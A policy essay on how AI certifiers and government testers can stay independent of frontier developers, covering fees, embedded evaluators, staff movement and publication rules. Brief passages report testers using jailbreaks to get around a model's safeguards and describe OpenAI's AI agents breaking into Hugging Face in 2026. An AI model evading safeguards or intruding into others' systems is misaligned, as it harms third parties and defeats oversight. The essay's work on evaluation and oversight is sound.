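Suppose a certifier earns $50 million a year from clients who pay equal fees, and spends $45 million, mostly on staff it can't quickly dismiss. If it has 500 clients and an angry one leaves, it loses $100,000 in income and its profit falls from $5 million to $4.9 million. If it has only five, losing one takes away $10 million and leaves it with a $5 million loss. In general, when costs are fixed and *n* clients pay equal fees, losing one turns the profit into a loss if 1/*n* is larger than the profit margin. At a 10% margin, that applies to any certifier with fewer than ten clients.

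The threat of losing a licence has to be stronger too. Assume that an honest report costs the certifier one client for good, and that a lenient one risks its licence and therefore all its income. Leniency pays unless

chance of losing the licence > 1/*n*.

To make honesty the better choice for certifiers with 500 clients each, a regulator needs to catch and close one lenient certifier in 500. If they have only five clients each, it needs to catch and close more than one in five. Few regulators could manage that, and a regulator overseeing only three qualified certifiers might not dare to close any. When American prosecutors settled with KPMG over illegal tax shelters in 2005 instead of taking it to trial, many people feared that a conviction would leave only three large audit firms.

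A large, diversified certifier such as DEKRA or Deloitte could lose every frontier AI client with little effect on its revenue, which is a good reason to prefer it to a start-up that only certifies frontier AI. But the partner who runs the AI practice may depend on the same five clients for a bonus or a career, and a large firm often sells the developers other services that it doesn't want to lose. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had thousands of other clients, but Enron was the largest client of its Houston office.

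Reputation might also help, because a certifier with no reputation would be worthless to its clients. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors may have stronger reasons to protect their reputations in a concentrated market, but that even very concentrated markets in the United States have failed to keep reports reliable. One example is credit rating, where three well-known agencies dominated the market.

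#### What random assignment would miss

In Gujarat, a factory that disliked its auditor could not refuse to have the same one again and had no other obvious way to punish it. There were 42 audit firms in the first year, and a textile factory that paid $480 for an audit was unlikely to try to win the favour of all of them before knowing which one it would be assigned.

A frontier developer could quite easily give every certifier something to lose, whichever one the draw selected. If there were five qualified certifiers and the developer gave each a $5 million consulting contract, it would spend $25 million, a small amount next to the $300 million that a month's delay cost in the earlier example of capture. Even without such contracts, all five would know that the same few companies will come up again in next year's draw, and that these companies have enough influence to get an unusually strict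 certifier removed from the list by complaining about it.

The draw would therefore have to come with a ban on certifiers doing other business with any frontier developer, not just the one they are auditing that year. This is a harsh condition for a firm that would get perhaps one frontier audit a year. Some good firms would decline, which would make the list even shorter.

### What public bodies should do themselves

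As a remedy, a public body can also do much of the work itself, which is easier in a small industry with only a few developers and a limited number of new models each year. Stein and colleagues reached this conclusion in 2024, when governments had only recently begun testing frontier models. A regulator could never test every radio device on the market, but there might be few enough frontier models for public testers to handle.

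Under their three-step method, the government first considers how serious and uncertain the danger is, how sensitive the information is and how hard the company's claims are to check. It then asks who has, or could build, the staff and access to do the audit, and finally matches the auditor to the task. For AI, this suggests using public testers or publicly appointed experts for work that involves a model's internal workings or attempts to draw out abilities that could help someone build a weapon. Private firms could check company governance, security systems and standard benchmarks, while a public body judges their work.

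The division makes sense given the certification failures. A private auditor who misses a gap in a company's paperwork has probably done limited harm, and another auditor can find it the next year. A missed weapons capability may be impossible to correct after release. Stein and colleagues also write that an auditor selected by the client may have to be lenient to get the job again, while one selected by a public body has to do good work. They present this as an ideal and add that many publicly appointed auditors also have conflicts, such as working as consultants.

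Stein and colleagues' comparison of AI with older industries needs some caution. They used aviation as an example of heavy public involvement, yet the FAA left important checks on the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. A law that gives dangerous tests to a public body should also limit what that body may delegate. Stein and colleagues also thought a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for AI audits. The American centre's 2026 funding, about $15 million by Transformer's count, seems too small for that.

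### How to hire the private auditors

Private firms will probably do some of the certification work under any realistic plan. Governments have several ways to make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

The simplest remedy is for a public body to appoint the auditor. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a similar system for credit ratings, in which a board would have assigned agencies to rate complex securities. The final law only ordered a study, and the regulator never set up the system. Opponents of such schemes worry, with some justification, that an agency guaranteed work has less reason to do it well. Appointment also shifts the source of pressure on the auditor from the company to the government. Officials could send a friendly auditor to a company the government favors, or a hostile one to a company that had angered the president. A random draw among auditors with the right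 expertise would prevent both, though the result would be fairly predictable if only three qualified.

Companies could still pay for audits through a pool. Illinois law already makes each large frontier developer pay a share of the state's costs in administering the law. Legislators could add the auditors' fees to that charge and have the state pay the auditors. Developers would spend about the same but couldn't withhold payment from a particular auditor. The fee has to cover a thorough audit, since a low fee would encourage the same shortcuts as in Gujarat. California's "reasonable market rates" offer little protection against this, because a market with five buyers may settle on a low price.

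Rotating auditors looks like a weaker safeguard. Gujarat limited auditors to three years with a factory, but false reporting was still widespread because the factory chose the next auditor. A frontier AI auditor that rotated off one developer would seek work from the others, which would have heard how it behaved. A new team may also need months to understand a developer's systems. If a public body appointed the auditors, rotation could still help by stopping a team from becoming too close to one company. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where auditors need time to learn about the client.

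Liability would make certifiers pay for some of their mistakes. Standard & Poor's agreed in 2015 to pay $1.375 billion to settle American claims over its mortgage ratings, and a Paris appeal court held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2021 to some of the women with PIP breast implants. Both came years after the harm, when many of the people responsible had probably moved on. A certifier also can't pay more than its assets and insurance cover. If one with $50 million in assets and $100 million in insurance wrongly cleared a model that then caused $1 billion in damage, victims could recover at most 15% of their losses from it. Compulsory insurance would still be worthwhile, because an insurer with $100 million at risk has a reason to check how the certifier works before anything goes wrong.

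Re-checks by a public laboratory seem the most valuable addition, because they can reveal a poor audit whether the cause was money, laziness or a deceptive client. But the Gujarat design needs changing for so few companies. If five certifiers each did one frontier audit a year and a laboratory repeated a random fifth of the audits, a given certifier would have a 51% chance (0.8³) of going three years without a re-check. The laboratory should instead repeat a fifth of the tests in every audit and choose them after the certifier has finished.

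It would also need a fair way to handle disagreement. Two people who measure the same waste water with the same equipment should get similar numbers, but one AI tester may draw out a dangerous ability that an equally honest one missed, so a single difference proves little. The regulator would have grounds to investigate if one certifier's tests repeatedly found less than the laboratory's, and always in the client's favour.

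## How much do access, staff and secrecy limit independence in practice?

A public laboratory can re-check a certifier's work only if it can run the model, and a law that protects its budget and director doesn't guarantee that access. The laboratory also has to hire from a small group of experts, many of whom have worked for the companies it tests or could earn more there. Even with access and staff, it can do little for the public if its findings stay secret.

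### Models by agreement

Most government testers see unreleased models because developers choose to share them. In 2024 the US institute announced voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. The detailed terms of such agreements have mostly stayed private, so outsiders have to infer them from published results and from what private evaluators disclose about similar deals.

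The joint British and American evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggests that the terms allowed unflattering findings. FedScoop reports that the testers used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, to obtain answers the model should have refused. The institutes published the results about four weeks after the model's release, when customers were already using it.

Testers may also see a model before it is finished. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates. A company still has time to fix what testers find in an early version, but the final model may behave differently.

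Some agreements have given developers control over publication. METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the text. In October 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets (NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*).

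A developer can hinder a tester it dislikes without refusing access. It can send the model a week late, limit how many questions the testers may put to it, hide the model's written reasoning, or take days to answer technical queries. Each of these could have an innocent explanation, so a tester would struggle to prove retaliation. A private evaluator can also lose the next job, since the companies choose who reviews them. A government institute is harder to replace, but it still has a reason to be tactful if the company can leave the agreement at any time.

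### The power to demand a model

The EU has been in a stronger position since August 2026. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can order the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over documents. If these aren't enough to determine whether the provider has followed the rules, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk across the EU, it can use Article 92 to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through the provider's API or by other technical means, including source code. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

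This power suits an investigation better than routine testing before a launch. The Act mainly covers models that a company has put on the European market, so a developer could keep its most capable model for internal use or release it elsewhere first. Meta held back some of its models from the EU in 2024, citing uncertainty about European rules. A fine also can't make a company's engineers helpful. Testers often need to know how the company trained a model or which of its own tests gave odd results, and they can't easily demand information they don't know exists.

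The Commission's power to compel access to models may be valuable even if it is rarely used, because a tester that can get the next model without the developer's consent can publish a harsh report on the current one. British and American testers have no general power of this kind.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. These evaluators are private organisations, but the terms of the agreements show how much a developer will concede when no law compels it to.

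Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a six-person METR team "employee-like access". The team has company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but it can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the company worries that the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for its rivals. For the same reason, METR staff on other projects can't see the team's work.

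Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted (Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026)). Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs the company's approval to publish.

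In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access. The arrangements in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, are narrower. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has a team of six for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The nonprofit Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. METR will examine one large training run, and Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models, will mostly help OpenAI's own researchers.

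| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | About the same as internal risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts |
| Talking to staff | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague, outside the barred categories | Pre-approved employees; OpenAI must hear of substantive talks with others | Researchers OpenAI has approved |
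| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publishing | No veto | Facts learned from staff need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | No results on internal-only models |

Apollo's rule on conversations could matter a lot. If an engineer tells Apollo that a team ignored a warning about a model, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo finds separate proof. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal, but that only hints at what happened. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, also complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's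 internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

Employees may also be wary of talking. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi reports that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. All three had been closely involved in a METR inquiry at OpenAI. Even if the dismissals were fair, a colleague deciding whether to report a problem would probably have them in mind.

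That inquiry also shows that access is of little use without enough time. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two researchers from METR and one from another nonprofit investigated the break-in and had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they called significantly worse than a human researcher's (Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026)).

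Money seems to be less of a problem for METR. It relies on donations and takes no payment from the AI companies, although they give it free use of their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. By August 2026 METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, nearly five times what the US government's testing centre has for the year. Anthropic does, however, pay the consultancy Accenture to embed evaluators. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

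#### A verdict without most of the evidence

METR's most important report so far came from a separate project that began before the embedded team arrived. For about 11 weeks, METR researchers studied internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI was probably the main reason.

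Under this agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers go faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that the redactions covered METR's analysis of what might slow the acceleration.

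Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show rivals how to achieve it and so worsen the risk METR was worried about (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). His argument is reasonable, and the redactions didn't hide the alarming conclusion. But a frontier company could use the same argument to withhold almost anything interesting about how it works.

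Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that a trusted evaluator's verdict is a poor substitute for evidence. Accountants can audit a company in private because they share settled methods, but nobody yet has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Researchers can't develop one if they see only each other's conclusions. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity.

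METR has publicly criticised Anthropic. A review it published in May 2026 found that part of the company's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). In November it criticised the August report. In the public version, Anthropic had said that research had "not yet" sped up by a factor of 2, while in the private version it gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

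Anthropic gave METR more access in October despite the criticism in May. This is good evidence that a developer can tolerate an unwelcome review, but METR still depends on the company's willingness to do so. If a few scientists at a public institute had a legal right to read the redacted pages, they could tell the public whether the evidence supports METR's conclusion, and they would not need to repeat the whole study.

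### What happened to the bank examiners

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though it admits that the parallel is imperfect. American bank examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records, and the bank can't choose them or send them away. Their agency can order the bank to change its practices. But the examiners can't publish what they find, because examination reports and ratings are confidential by law. METR, by contrast, can publish what it finds at Anthropic but can't insist on staying.

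Legal power did not make the New York Fed's bank examiners tough on the banks they supervised. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor and former banker, to review its supervision of banks. His 2009 report, based on interviews with about two dozen people, found that staff had been too deferential to banks and too slow to press their concerns. Examiners deferred without being threatened or bribed, because they relied on the banks for information and wanted to keep relations friendly. They were also reluctant to contradict their own bosses, and seeking internal agreement tended to weaken their findings. Embedded AI evaluators will face the same temptation to defer, perhaps more strongly, because they lack the examiners' right to demand information.

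Beim's review of the New York Fed recommended hiring outspoken experts. The Fed recruited new specialists, among them Carmen Segarra, a lawyer whom it placed at Goldman Sachs in 2011. She concluded that Goldman had no proper firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and her superiors disagreed. The Fed dismissed her after seven months. She claimed this was because she wouldn't change her finding, while the Fed blamed her performance. A court threw out her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding who was right. In 2014 journalists broadcast recordings she had made of meetings, which suggested that some of the Fed's deference to banks had survived the review.

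Comparing examiners' judgments may work better than urging examiners to be tough. State and federal examiners take turns inspecting many American banks on a fixed timetable, so researchers can compare how they judge the same bank. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) found in *Inconsistent Regulators* that federal examiners were about twice as likely as state examiners to downgrade a bank. If two AI evaluators took turns inside a company, a similar gap between their judgments would eventually show which one was too lenient, though with only four or five developers this could take many years.

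### Testers who could earn more elsewhere

In 2025 UK AISI advertised senior technical jobs at up to £145,000, more than half of it a special allowance on top of normal civil service pay. The main American federal pay scale had a maximum of $195,200. Anthropic often advertised research jobs with salaries starting above $300,000, before any shares. Some people accept the lower salary because they care about the work or want to see models from several companies, but a public institute can't count on keeping them for long.

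People move between the government institutes and the AI companies in both directions. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Elizabeth Kelly was director of the American institute when it tested Anthropic's model, and she joined Anthropic after leaving. Rishi Sunak, who founded UK AISI, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025 and said he would give the money to charity. Nothing suggests that Kelly or Sunak favoured the companies while in office, and Kelly's institute had published the finding that jailbreaks worked on Anthropic's model.

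Research on other industries has found both harm and benefit in this kind of staff movement. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) studied American patent examiners who later went to work for firms that apply for patents. The examiners had granted their future employers' applications over 10% more often than expected. They were also lenient towards other firms they might have hoped to join, and the extra patents were of lower quality, as measured by how often later patents cited them.

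Credit ratings show a similar pattern. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared analysts' ratings with another agency's ratings of the same companies. It found that analysts inflated the ratings of companies that were about to hire them, but not those of the other companies they covered. *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2020) found that analysts who later moved to investment banks had generally been more accurate than their colleagues, except when rating securities sold by the bank that hired them.

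The best evidence of stricter work comes from the SEC. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 cases of misleading accounts. Those who later joined law firms that defend such cases had, on average, pursued tougher outcomes while at the SEC, apparently to demonstrate their skill. Lawyers based in Washington were a partial exception. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for a revolving-door explanation of why state bank examiners were more lenient.

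Together, these results suggest that the prospect of a private job makes people work harder in general but go easier on the firm they hope to join. Prosecutors have less reason to go easy, because the law firms that might hire them want formidable lawyers and aren't the defendants. AI testers are closer to patent examiners, because the best-paid jobs are at the companies whose models they judge. They may therefore do excellent work on most models but word a report on a prospective employer's model too gently. However, the studies used thousands of past decisions on patents and ratings, and nobody has enough AI evaluations to repeat them for AI testers.

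### Conflict rules for a tiny pool of experts

A ban on hiring anyone from the industry would do more harm than good. Suppose an institute has 12 senior testers, of whom five used to work at Anthropic, three at OpenAI, two at Google and two at none of them. If former employees had to recuse themselves from decisions about their old company for two years, the institute would have seven people to judge an Anthropic model, nine for OpenAI and ten for Google. A rule that excluded anyone who had worked at a frontier company would leave two. Recusal is therefore workable even in a small field.

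Testers who own shares in a developer still have a conflict of interest. A former Anthropic employee who kept $5 million of its stock would lose $100,000 if a critical report on the company lowered the share price by 2%, and could gain from a critical report on OpenAI. Testers should have to sell their shares in every frontier developer. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, but selling will become easier as the companies list on stock exchanges. American law already lets officials postpone capital gains tax when ethics rules force them to sell, and other governments could copy that.

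Cooling-off periods bar former officials from certain jobs for a set time after they leave. Since 2005, the United States has barred examiners who led a bank's supervision from working for that bank for a year after leaving. A similar ban could stop AI testers from joining a company whose model they recently tested, which would weaken their hope of an immediate reward. A ban on joining any AI company would be stricter, but few talented researchers would apply for a job that might keep them out of such a fast-moving field for a year. A government could pay them during that year. Paying ten leavers £145,000 each would cost £1.45 million, a little over 2% of UK AISI's budget.

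Another rule for rating agencies would suit AI testing. If an analyst goes to work for a company they rated, American law requires the agency to review the analyst's work on that company over the previous year and correct any rating the conflict influenced. Similarly, when a tester joins a developer, an institute could have a colleague repeat some of that person's tests. This would not restrict anyone's career, and testers who knew about the review would have less to gain from leniency.

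Organisations can have conflicts of interest too. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire became one of the four assessors, and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is to its credit, but an evaluator that a developer might still buy is more exposed to this conflict than one that has promised never to sell.

### Dangerous secrets and embarrassing ones

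Some findings should stay secret. If testers discover prompts that make a model explain how to grow a dangerous virus, publishing them would help people misuse the model. Evaluators also hold information that attackers want. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but called both incidents near-misses.

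Classification, the formal system for keeping national security information secret, can protect such details, but it can also protect officials from embarrassment. A US Air Force bomber crashed in 1948 while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board sued. The government refused to show its accident report even to the judge, and in 1953 the Supreme Court accepted its claim of military secrecy. When the report became public decades later, it contained little about the secret equipment but described poor maintenance, including a missing part that Air Force orders required. A later court declined to reopen the case, reasoning that the report might have looked sensitive at the time. Even an honest official may find it easy to see a security risk in a document that would also embarrass a colleague.

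An American executive order forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or embarrassment, but the person who decides usually works for the government that would be embarrassed. Britain's Freedom of Information Act exempts information that came from GCHQ and the other intelligence agencies from disclosure, whatever the public interest in releasing it. The more closely an AI institute works with these agencies, the more of its results could fall under that exemption. A government may not even need to classify results to keep them from the public, since the American centre reportedly stopped publishing on an instruction from White House officials.

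A better law would make publication the default and require a reason for each exception. Software security offers a precedent. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. The delay protects users while the maker works on a fix, and the deadline stops the maker from postponing publication indefinitely. An AI testing law could set different rules for different kinds of information.

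| Information | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| That a test took place, who ran it and how long they had | Publish when the company releases the model, or 90 days after the test if it hasn't |
| Whether the model exceeded a published danger limit, and how sure the testers are | The same |
| Methods and scores | The same, without details that would help an attacker |
| A way around the model's safeguards | Publish in general terms after a fix or after 90 days, whichever comes first |
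| Instructions for making a weapon | Keep secret; show to a security-cleared committee of parliament |
| Trade secrets such as model architecture | Keep secret; an outside reviewer checks the claim |

If a test showed that a model could guide untrained people through seven of the ten main steps of making a virus, and the government's published limit was five, the public would learn within 90 days that the model had exceeded the limit, but not which seven steps or what the model told the volunteers. The institute would mark each redaction with its legal category and the office that requested it. It would also state whether the missing material changes how far readers can rely on the conclusion. METR's report on Anthropic already includes something like this statement. Parliament's committee would receive the full document on the same day, so a minister couldn't keep the result from everyone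 by calling it secret.

Companies should be able to correct mistakes before publication but not approve the text. American air accident investigators work this way. The manufacturer's engineers help establish the facts, because they know the aircraft best, but the investigators write the analysis and decide the probable cause without them.

The rule for unreleased models would be the hardest to get companies to accept. Transluce can't publish anything about OpenAI's internal-only models, yet a company may use such a model for months to write code and do research, and the model could cause harm during that time. Publishing its test results might reveal the company's plans or show foreign spies which model is worth stealing. A government could reasonably allow longer publication delays for these models if the committee saw the results at once.

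Developers might also share less with a tester that has to publish. An institute that receives models by agreement would then have to choose between fulfilling its duty to the public and keeping full access. A publication duty therefore works best alongside a power to demand the model, like the EU's.
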